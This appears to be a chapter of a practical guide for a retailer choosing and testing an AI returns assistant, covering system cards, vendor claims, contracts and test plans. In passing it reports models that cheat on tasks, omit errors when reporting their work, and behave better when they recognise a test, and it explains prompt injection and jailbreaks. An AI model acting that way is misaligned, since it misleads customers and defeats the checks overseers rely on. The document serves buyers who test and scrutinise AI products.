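- A judgement is a conclusion that somebody at the vendor drew from the evidence. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) at "low". Nobody can rerun that, though a reader can ask what evidence would have changed it.
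- A promise concerns the future, and its exact wording matters. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the company's own account of one commitment, from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". A small, cheap model could fall under the first wording and escape the second.

Many statements look like measurements but lack a number readers need to interpret them. Mint reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 produces about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than its predecessor, but the effect on a product depends on how often the predecessor blocked conversations wrongly. If it wrongly blocked 2% of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations, the new version would still wrongly block about 360. If it wrongly blocked 0.1%, the new version would wrongly block about 18.

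The retailer then writes down who ran each test, which for most tests will be the vendor. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats a system card as potentially authoritative on the vendor's declared test protocol, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. If a card mentions outside testers, the reader needs to know their names, which version of the model they tested and what access they had. For instance, the summary of the Opus 5.5 card says that external testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, but that sentence alone doesn't show how thorough the testing was.

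### Two current cards, read for the retailer

The newest and largest models are not the obvious choice for a returns assistant. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the model for everyday work and Astra for the hardest projects. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for both GPT-6.2 models in November.

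**Refusals.** Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests", which is a good sign for a shop. It gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance. The closest a shop is likely to come to surveillance is somebody trying to get another person's delivery address, so the retailer has a reason to test that over several turns instead of with a single question.

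OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that it then adjusted the models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests", and describes the problem as only partly mitigated. Such an adjustment can also make a model refuse innocent requests, so the retailer should check that a customer who writes that her heater is smoking still gets an answer.

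**Manipulation through documents.** In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to get the model to follow them. The retailer's staff write the returns policies, but the assistant also reads customers' messages and perhaps product reviews, where an attacker could hide instructions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. It also says that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. The retailer should find the results behind that statement and check where the instructions came from. In its overview of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls that model "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

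Each vendor compares its new model with its own previous one. If the old model followed 20% of hidden instructions and the new one follows 5%, that is a large improvement, but one hidden instruction in twenty still works. The retailer also can't use the two statements to choose between the vendors, because the tests and starting points differ.

**Invented answers.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has separate sections on hallucinations (invented answers), cases that users flagged, and a broken search tool. The last may be the most relevant, because the retailer's document search will sometimes fail and the assistant should then say that it cannot find the policy. But GPT-6 Sol is two releases older than GPT-6.2 Sol. With either vendor's card, the retailer needs to know whether the model was answering from memory or from documents it was given. A model that gets historical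 dates wrong might still quote a returns policy accurately, and the reverse is possible too.

**Tool use.** Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in tasks where the model operates a computer. Neither setting resembles a refund system. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so customers would probably see better results with those safeguards on. The retailer has to ask which of them apply to a rented endpoint.

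The GPT-6.2 finding is more relevant to the retailer's product. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The equivalent here would be an assistant that tells a customer her money is on its way after the refund software has returned an error. A tester can find out in an afternoon how often that happens by making the refund software fail on purpose.

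After reading both cards, the retailer would still have to put these questions to each vendor:

1. How often does the model invent an answer when the supplied documents do not contain one?
2. What share of prompt injections succeed, after how many attempts, and with which filters switched on?
3. How often does the model call a tool with the wrong amount, call it twice, or report success after an error?
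4. Which languages did the vendor test, as opposed to train on?
5. Which of the safeguards in the card apply to this endpoint by default, and can the vendor change them without notice?
6. How long will the vendor keep serving this version?

### Why vendors leave things out

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. It described GPT-5.2's training data in one general sentence about public internet material, partners' data, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Safety is also a plausible reason for some gaps in the GPT-6.2 results. Infobae reports that the outside firm Irregular found previously unknown flaws in widely used software with Astra's help, and that these are still going through responsible disclosure, which gives the software's makers time to fix flaws before they are made public.

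Anthropic's cards are longer than OpenAI's, which the commentator thezvi says in *GPT 5.5* give little information by comparison. But Anthropic also withholds material. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to publish key information about evaluations "not including sensitive details", and the public version of the August 2026 risk report, which its recent cards rely on, is redacted.

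*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives a more mundane explanation. Good documentation takes staff time and cooperation between teams that normally work separately, and vendors face few consequences for skimping on it. This seems to explain the gaps that matter to the retailer better than concern about competitors or attackers, who would learn little from how often a model invents a refund policy.

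### What studies of disclosure have found

Mamirov and colleagues looked at documentation for five leading models and at 100 model cards on Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

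They then scored 50 models for completeness, giving the most weight to safety topics. Some large developers, including xAI and Anthropic, reached about 80%, and most others fell below 60%. Hallucinations were one of the weakest topics, with the 50 models losing 124 of 200 possible points. The scoring cost less than $3 because three language models did it by voting on web search results. Information that the search missed therefore counted as undisclosed, and a detailed but misleading section would have scored well.

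The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led team, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the team changed its indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects.

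xAI is near the top of one study and at the bottom of the other. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to critical risks and safety evaluation, which xAI writes about, while the Index asks much more about data, computing and use. A transparency score is worth little to a deployer who has not checked which questions went into it.

A retailer that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) depends even more on the card, because it doesn't have a hosting company's filters. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 75.2% had some safety-specific content, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The last figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because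 their cards and licences don't mention the policy that Alibaba publishes elsewhere.

The 75.2% is generous because Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related keywords. They note that many safety sections contain only a disclaimer that the model "may generate harmful content", with no test or observed failure to support it. A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance vocabulary its card contained.

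### Two proposals for better reporting

EvalCards, from Dhar and colleagues, is a short summary in a fixed format. It lists the languages and input types the developer tested, then each benchmark with its metric, prompting method and score, then safety tests and outside risk assessments. The team tried to fill it in for three models using public documents. For OLMo 2, they found safety results only as one average over six datasets, which could hide a serious weakness on any one of them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no specific safety evaluation. In its launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings.

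The retailer could use the blank form as a checklist straight away, though Dhar and colleagues say its usefulness still needs to be validated empirically. They want user studies of whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project with a confusingly similar name. Its website automatically gathers published results and has about 102,000 for 5,816 models. For each result, it shows who reported the score and flags missing settings, thin documentation and disagreement between sources. In this collection, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same pair, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the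 basic settings and the developers gave none.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their flags have limits. A complete record may still describe a poor test. The site relies on reporters to say whether they are independent of the developer. It marks scores as divergent when they differ by more than 5%, without allowing for chance, even though the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% on 200 questions extends 5.5 points each way. The collection leans towards English benchmarks and the largest models. The retailer can use the site to see that a score is hard to interpret, but not to find out whether the model will handle returns well.

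### What the law makes vendors disclose

| Law and duty | Who must disclose | To whom | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53: information on capabilities and limitations | Vendors of general-purpose models | Companies building the model into a product | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53: technical documentation | Same | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
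| EU AI Act, Article 53: summary of training content | Same | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53: report on each new frontier model | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53: safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The public | 1 January 2026 |

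Only the first row helps the retailer. If it builds its own assistant on a model sold in the EU, it counts as a company integrating that model, and the model's vendor must give it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If it buys a finished assistant instead, the vendor must give that information to the company that built the assistant, and the retailer has to get it through its contract. Vendors of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the first two rows, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk.

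The Act requires this information to cover intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and sizes, licence, and the type and origin of training data. It does not require test results. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a standard form that marks which entries go to companies building on the model. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to answer those companies' requests for further information within 14 days in normal circumstances. The retailer can send its six questions under that commitment, though a vendor may still withhold trade secrets. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 53 since 2 August 2026.

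SB 53 lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a system card. The basic report covers details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so these assessments don't cover ordinary product errors such as a misstated returns policy. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

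### Audits and certificates

A vendor may answer the retailer's questions with an audit report or a certificate. An outside audit is evidence that specific people tested one version of the product, with the access they had, against a specific set of criteria. Irregular's work with GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence that the model can find and exploit software flaws, but it isn't evidence of how the model handles refunds. The retailer should read an audit the same way it reads a model card, and also ask who paid for it, who chose the tests, and whether the auditor could publish without the vendor's approval. If the vendor has since changed the model or the safeguards, the audit describes an earlier version of the product.

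ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, not for its products. The system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks through which the company runs its AI work. An auditor examines documents and samples of records, and the certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company could measure a 3% rate of wrong answers, record the risk, decide to accept it and still pass.

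The certificate is some evidence that the vendor has a process for handling complaints and incidents and that somebody is responsible for it, which will matter to the retailer when something breaks. But Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, twenty months before it released Opus 5.5, and the retailer can't use it to work out how often that model fails. The retailer should check which body issued a certificate and whether that body is accredited, then read the scope statement, because the certificate may cover the team that trains the vendor's models but not the team that runs the chat product it is selling.

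## Checking a vendor's performance and safety claims

Suppose a software company offers the retailer a finished returns assistant, advertised as "95% accurate" and "hallucination-free". The retailer can't test either claim yet, because it doesn't know what the company tested or counted as an error.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

The retailer first restates the claim in six parts. After a few emails it might have this:

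| Part | What the advertised 95% turns out to mean |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1 of the assistant, with a demonstration shop's documents |
| Task | Answering written questions about returns, without paying refunds |
| Test items | 500 questions that the vendor's staff wrote |
| Measure | Share of answers that an LLM judge passed, leaving out questions the assistant declined |
| Comparison | The vendor's previous version, at 91% |
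| Conditions | English only, one question per conversation, one run per question |

The fourth row alone can change the accuracy figure. If the assistant declined 100 of the 500 questions and answered 380 of the other 400 correctly, its accuracy is 95% by the vendor's measure but 76% across all 500 questions.

Four steps remain:

1. Compare the tested system with the one on sale. The model version, filters, languages and price plan should all match what the retailer would receive.
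2. Ask who chose the questions, who scored the answers, and whether anyone could drop a bad result before publication.
3. Repeat the test on a small sample of real customer questions.
4. Put whatever matters into the contract.

A small sample is enough to expose a large exaggeration. A product that is 95% accurate should get about five of 100 questions wrong, and it would get ten or more wrong less than 3% of the time. If the retailer counts 12 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 7% to 20%, and the retailer has reason to ask the vendor for an explanation. The retailer's questions may be harder than the vendor's, for example, which the retailer can check by running some of the vendor's questions too.

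"Hallucination-free" is easier to refute, since one confirmed hallucination is enough. The argument is then about what counts as one.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal research companies in the United States, both launched AI research tools in late 2023. Courts had already punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the companies advertised accordingly. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieving real cases and statutes for the model cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

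*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested those claims with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running any, so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a mistake that a good answer should correct. The researchers pasted each question into the products and scored the replies by hand. A fourth scorer, who had not seen the first scores, rechecked 48 replies and agreed with the first scores on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77, which corrects for chance agreement).

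"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted a reply as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, LexisNexis's tool described a real case by a different judge. The link to the case worked, so the citation was free of hallucination by LexisNexis's definition.

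| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no proper answer. Westlaw's replies were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for at least one false statement.

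These results refute any claim that the tools had eliminated hallucinations. A law firm can't use the rates to predict how often its own lawyers will encounter hallucinations, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions difficult and say that the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

Both vendors objected, with some justification. The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides. The company replied that this tool was not meant for general legal research. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and not received it. A law firm's knowledge officer put one of the failed questions to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer. But when Thomson Reuters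 then gave the researchers access, Westlaw hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools over the full set of questions.

Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, which is a respectable procedure. Both results could be right, since the tests used different questions. But the company's post did not include its questions, so outsiders could not rerun the test. At 90% accuracy, about one answer in ten is still wrong, which fits "nearly zero" only if hallucination means inventing a case or statute. The executive had used the word in that sense, and he later proposed dropping it. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" because people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

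LexisNexis told LawSites that the tests predated the improved version it released in late April 2024. It also used the study as advertising. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it promoted an accuracy rate more than three times that of Ask Practical Law AI, while conceding that the two products were not truly comparable. The company maintained that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not that the product would be perfect.

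Some legal tech vendors have since softened their claims that their tools don't hallucinate. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) compared archived web pages with current ones and found that LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 post and removed its opening paragraph. A lawyer had quoted that paragraph to explain why he trusted the tool, but was still fined $3,500. Other vendors moved towards a "trust but verify" message. Harvey, a newer company, seems never to have promised zero hallucinations and published its own hallucination rate in 2024. Because vendors can change or remove their claims, buyers should save copies of advertisements as well as system cards.

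LLRX also warns against quoting the 2024 results as if they described today's tools. For Vals AI's more recent *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing, so the test doesn't help a law firm choose between Westlaw and Lexis.

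Subtler errors still reach courts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit dealt with briefs that a lawyer's office had drafted with CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters tool. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* describes inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings that the lawyer had not properly checked. One case doesn't show how often such errors occur, but a working link to a real case would not have prevented them.

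### A sepsis alarm and two definitions of sepsis

An older case from medicine also depended on a definition. Epic sells the electronic record systems that many American hospitals use, and offers an optional model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

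In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documents.

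Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at the alarm threshold the hospital used, which was within Epic's recommended range. Of 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, the model therefore caught about 840 and missed about 1,700, while raising about 6,100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. Of the hospitalisations without an alarm, 95% were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all hospitalisations.

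The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. The two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities. NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research, describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. Such a definition is poorly suited to early warning, because a doctor already suspects sepsis by the time treatment starts.

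Epic later overhauled the model. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Two claims that regulators challenged

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, alleging that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its rate accurately. It paid no penalty, but it agreed either to explain to customers what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor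 check them.

By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 3/0.00001 = 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support the advertised rate. At five minutes a summary, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 14 years for one full-time reviewer. Finding none in 3,000 summaries would support only a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the advertised one. An LLM judge could reduce the reading, but only if the company knew how many severe errors the judge missed.

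The definition of "severe" matters as much as the arithmetic. A hospital needs to know whether a wrong drug dose counts as severe if the nurse notices it in time.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A coin flip would be right about 50% of the time. The FTC also alleged that Workado claimed to have trained the underlying model on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when developers had trained or adjusted it to classify only academic writing. The claim failed on the "task" line of the retailer's table, because customers were checking marketing copy with a tool made for academic papers. The FTC's final order of August 2025 requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any such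 accuracy claim at the time it makes the claim, keep that evidence, and notify its customers of the settlement.

### Why one model gets several scores

A vendor can also quote an accurate score that a buyer will never reproduce, because a score can depend on the test harness (the software, tools and settings used to run the model). In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every vendor, and 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

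The foundation uses the lower score to compare vendors. A deployer should give more weight to the score from the harness closer to its own software. If the retailer's engineers won't use OpenAI's memory features, the higher score isn't evidence of how their product will perform.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The effect is larger in METR's measure because success tends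 to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot.

In customer service, a vendor's "resolution rate" may include conversations that the assistant closed without solving the problem, so the retailer should ask whether anybody checked that the customer was satisfied.

Test scores can mislead when the test itself has faults. In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular programming test, are faulty. If all of those tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. If some accept wrong solutions, a weak model's score will be too high. In either case, a difference of a few points between two models may come from the faulty tasks, so a buyer should ask whether anyone has reviewed the failures by hand.

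Testers often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measurement for a model, the scores were more than 5% apart in 51.9% of cases. Vendors still advertise leads smaller than 5%. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could barely separate the best models any more. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

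Keeping test questions secret solves one of these problems, because a vendor cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme, announced by NIST in July 2026, in which developers submit models for testing on hidden data. The programme starts with images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it cannot yet help the retailer check how a model handles returns. NIST warns that early results may not predict performance elsewhere and are not an endorsement of any product.

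### Models that recognise a test

People often drive more carefully when a police car is behind them, and a model may similarly behave better in a safety test than in use, but only if it can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, below the human comparison group's 0.92.

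A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some evidence that recognising a test does affect behaviour. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. The effect probably varies a good deal between models and scenarios, and Ulurmak and Kurban ask that such claims come with explicit conditions and denominators.

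A model that recognises some safety tests could misbehave more often in real use than the vendor's results suggest. Suppose it recognises 60% of test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The vendor would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 × 5% = 2%, but the rate in real use would be 5% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. Removing the transcripts in which the model mentions a test helps only partly, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

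This hardly matters for most of the retailer's worries. An assistant that misreads the returns policy will presumably misread it in a test too. The risk is greater for behaviour that the model could adjust depending on who seems to be using it, such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting that a refund failed. To test that behaviour, the retailer should use messages that look like real customers' messages, including typing errors, and avoid obvious placeholders such as order number 12345 or a customer called Test.

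### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Vendors often test a model without its filters, as Anthropic did in some of its Opus 5.5 tests. This is reasonable because filters can hide what the model itself would do. But the tested system then differs from the one on sale, so the results can make the product look better or worse than it is.

Only a test of the model and filter together gives the product's attack success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed against the model alone, and a separate test shows that the filter stops 90% of attacks. Multiplying these results predicts that two attacks will succeed against the product, but this assumes the filter is equally effective against the attacks that succeed against the model. It may well not be, since an instruction in an unusual language, for example, could get past both.

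With measures of ability, the error usually goes the other way. A security team might buy a model because it scored well at finding software flaws with its safeguards off, then discover that the public version refuses to do that work.

The retailer should ask for test results with the safeguards on and with them off. The first describes normal service, and the second shows what customers would see if the filter failed, as Microsoft's rule for confidential emails did.

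### Putting the claim into the contract

Sales material often has no legal force once the parties sign a contract. Many business contracts contain an entire agreement clause, under which only the written contract counts, and standard terms often exclude any promise of accuracy. Customers can hold the retailer responsible for the assistant's answers, so the retailer needs to know before signing what it could recover from the vendor.

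"The assistant shall be 98% accurate" is a weak term because the parties will argue about what it means. A usable term fixes the same six parts as the restated claim and specifies who draws the sample, who scores it, how disagreements are settled, and what the retailer gets if the product fails. The remedy might be a repair within 30 days, then a reduced fee, then the right to end the contract without penalty.

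The clause should also allow for chance. Suppose the parties agree on a failure rate of at most 2% and test 400 randomly chosen conversations a month. A product that fails exactly 2% of the time will produce more than eight failures in about two months out of five, so a limit of eight would often penalize a vendor that met the agreed rate. If the penalty starts at 14 failures, such a vendor will trigger it in only about 3% of months, but a product with twice the agreed failure rate will avoid it in about one month in four. A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake.

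The contract should cover some failures, such as showing one customer another's address, in a separate term that applies from the first case, rather than counting them in an average. It should also give the retailer the right to test the product, share the results with an adviser or regulator, and receive notice when the model changes.

A company that rents its model to thousands of businesses is unlikely to negotiate any of this with one online shop. The seller of a finished assistant might, and if it agrees to put the number from its brochure in the contract, that is some evidence that the number is accurate.

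### Ten questions for a vendor

The answers below are invented examples.

| Question | Sufficient answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version and settings produced this number, and would we get the same ones? | "Version 4.1 with both filters on. Your plan includes the same version and filters." | "All our customers benefit from our latest technology." |
| What did you count as an error? | "Any reply that states a rule missing from the policy or cites a page that doesn't support it." | "We use the industry definition of hallucination." |
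| Who chose the test questions? | "Two clients gave us 600 customer questions from May, after we had frozen the product." | "Our experts built a comprehensive test set." |
| Who scored the answers? | "Two people scored each one separately, with a kappa of 0.78. A third settled disagreements." | "Our AI verifies every response." |
| How many failures were there, in how many tests? | "18 in 600, so the interval is 1.9% to 4.7%. Here are the 18." | "Accuracy is above 97%." |
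| What did you leave out of the result? | "Nothing. The assistant declined 41 more questions, and we list those separately." | "The figure covers all valid responses." |
| Which harness did you use for the comparison with your competitor? | "The same public one for both. With our own tools we score eight points more, and you would have to install them." | "We lead the field on independent benchmarks." |
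| Were the safeguards on during the safety tests? | "We ran both. With ten attempts per attack, 9% of attacks succeeded with them off and 1% with them on." | "We build safety into every layer." |
| Could the model tell that it was in a test? | "It said so in 4% of transcripts. We also replayed real conversations and found a slightly higher failure rate." | "Our model behaves consistently in all settings." |
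| May we run our own questions and put the result in the contract? | "Yes. You can have a 30-day trial, and this is the accuracy clause our other clients signed." | "We'd be delighted to arrange a demonstration." |

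## Planning the tests before release

A test plan records what a deployer will test and which results would stop the release. IMDA's Starter Kit, which reached version 1.0 in January 2026, divides the work into three steps: identify the risks and set pass marks, run the tests, and assess the results. The pass marks come first because people who already know their product scored 93% can easily persuade themselves that 93% is enough.

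### Choosing the risks

The kit covers five risks:

- Hallucination and inaccuracy: the product gets facts wrong, or misstates a source such as a company policy.
- Bias in decision making: its decisions are systematically unfair to some group.
- Undesirable content: it produces text that is harmful, illegal or against the deployer's own rules.
- Data leakage: it reveals sensitive information.
- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: it gives way to messages written to override its safeguards.

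A deployer can start from a general list like this one and remove what doesn't apply, or start from what would hurt its own customers. IMDA considers both approaches reasonable and says they can be combined. The retailer took the second approach when it wrote down its six worst failures. Its list leaves out bias, although the assistant decides who gets a refund and might be more generous to customers who write fluent English. The kit has no heading for one failure on the retailer's list, a formal complaint that never reaches the staff. The kit also leaves most coverage of products that act through tools to later versions, so it helps more with wrong statements about refunds than with wrong payments.

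How much testing each risk gets then depends on its severity and likelihood. The retailer's assistant is open to the public, accepts any message and pays out money without a person checking. Wrong payments should therefore get far more test cases than off-topic chat.

### Testing the whole product, then its parts

In output testing, the tester sends messages to the finished product and judges its responses. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue for testing the finished product as well as the model. Component testing examines one part at a time to find where a fault lies.

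Suppose people mark, for each of 50 questions about returns, the passage in the retailer's documents that answers it. The assistant gets 42 questions right, and its records show what the search fetched:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search fetched the right passage | 38 | 2 |
| Search missed it | 4 | 6 |

Six of the eight wrong answers followed a failed search, so the engineers should work on the search before they rewrite the system prompt. If the assistant did as well on the ten questions where the search failed as on the other 40, it would get 47 or 48 right in total. The four right answers in the bottom row are also a problem, because the model probably guessed a common rule, such as 30 days for returns, and may keep guessing 30 days after the retailer changes its policy.

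Testers can also switch off a component and rerun the same tests. If the assistant refuses nine of 100 harmless requests with its input filter on and two with it off, the filter is causing most of the refusals. Both methods require access to the product's internals. Before signing, a retailer buying a finished assistant should ask whether it will be able to see which passages the search fetched.

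### Building the test set

Most of the retailer's test questions should be ones that customers often ask. The best source is old emails and chat logs, with personal details removed and spelling mistakes left in. If there are no logs, a model can write questions from the policy documents, but they tend to reuse the documents' wording, which makes the search look better than it is.

Some questions are rare but expensive to get wrong, such as one about a heater that fails after the normal returns period. The retailer should include more of these in the test than their share of real traffic, and score them separately so they don't distort the overall failure rate.

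The set also needs questions outside the product's scope, preferably only just outside it. For a flight-booking assistant, IMDA suggests a request to book a hotel or to cancel somebody else's ticket. A related test checks whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know something. KnowOrNot, a free tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, removes pieces of information from a knowledge base one at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer. The retailer can do this by hand by deleting the passage on faulty footwear, then asking about the boots to see whether the assistant admits it doesn't know.

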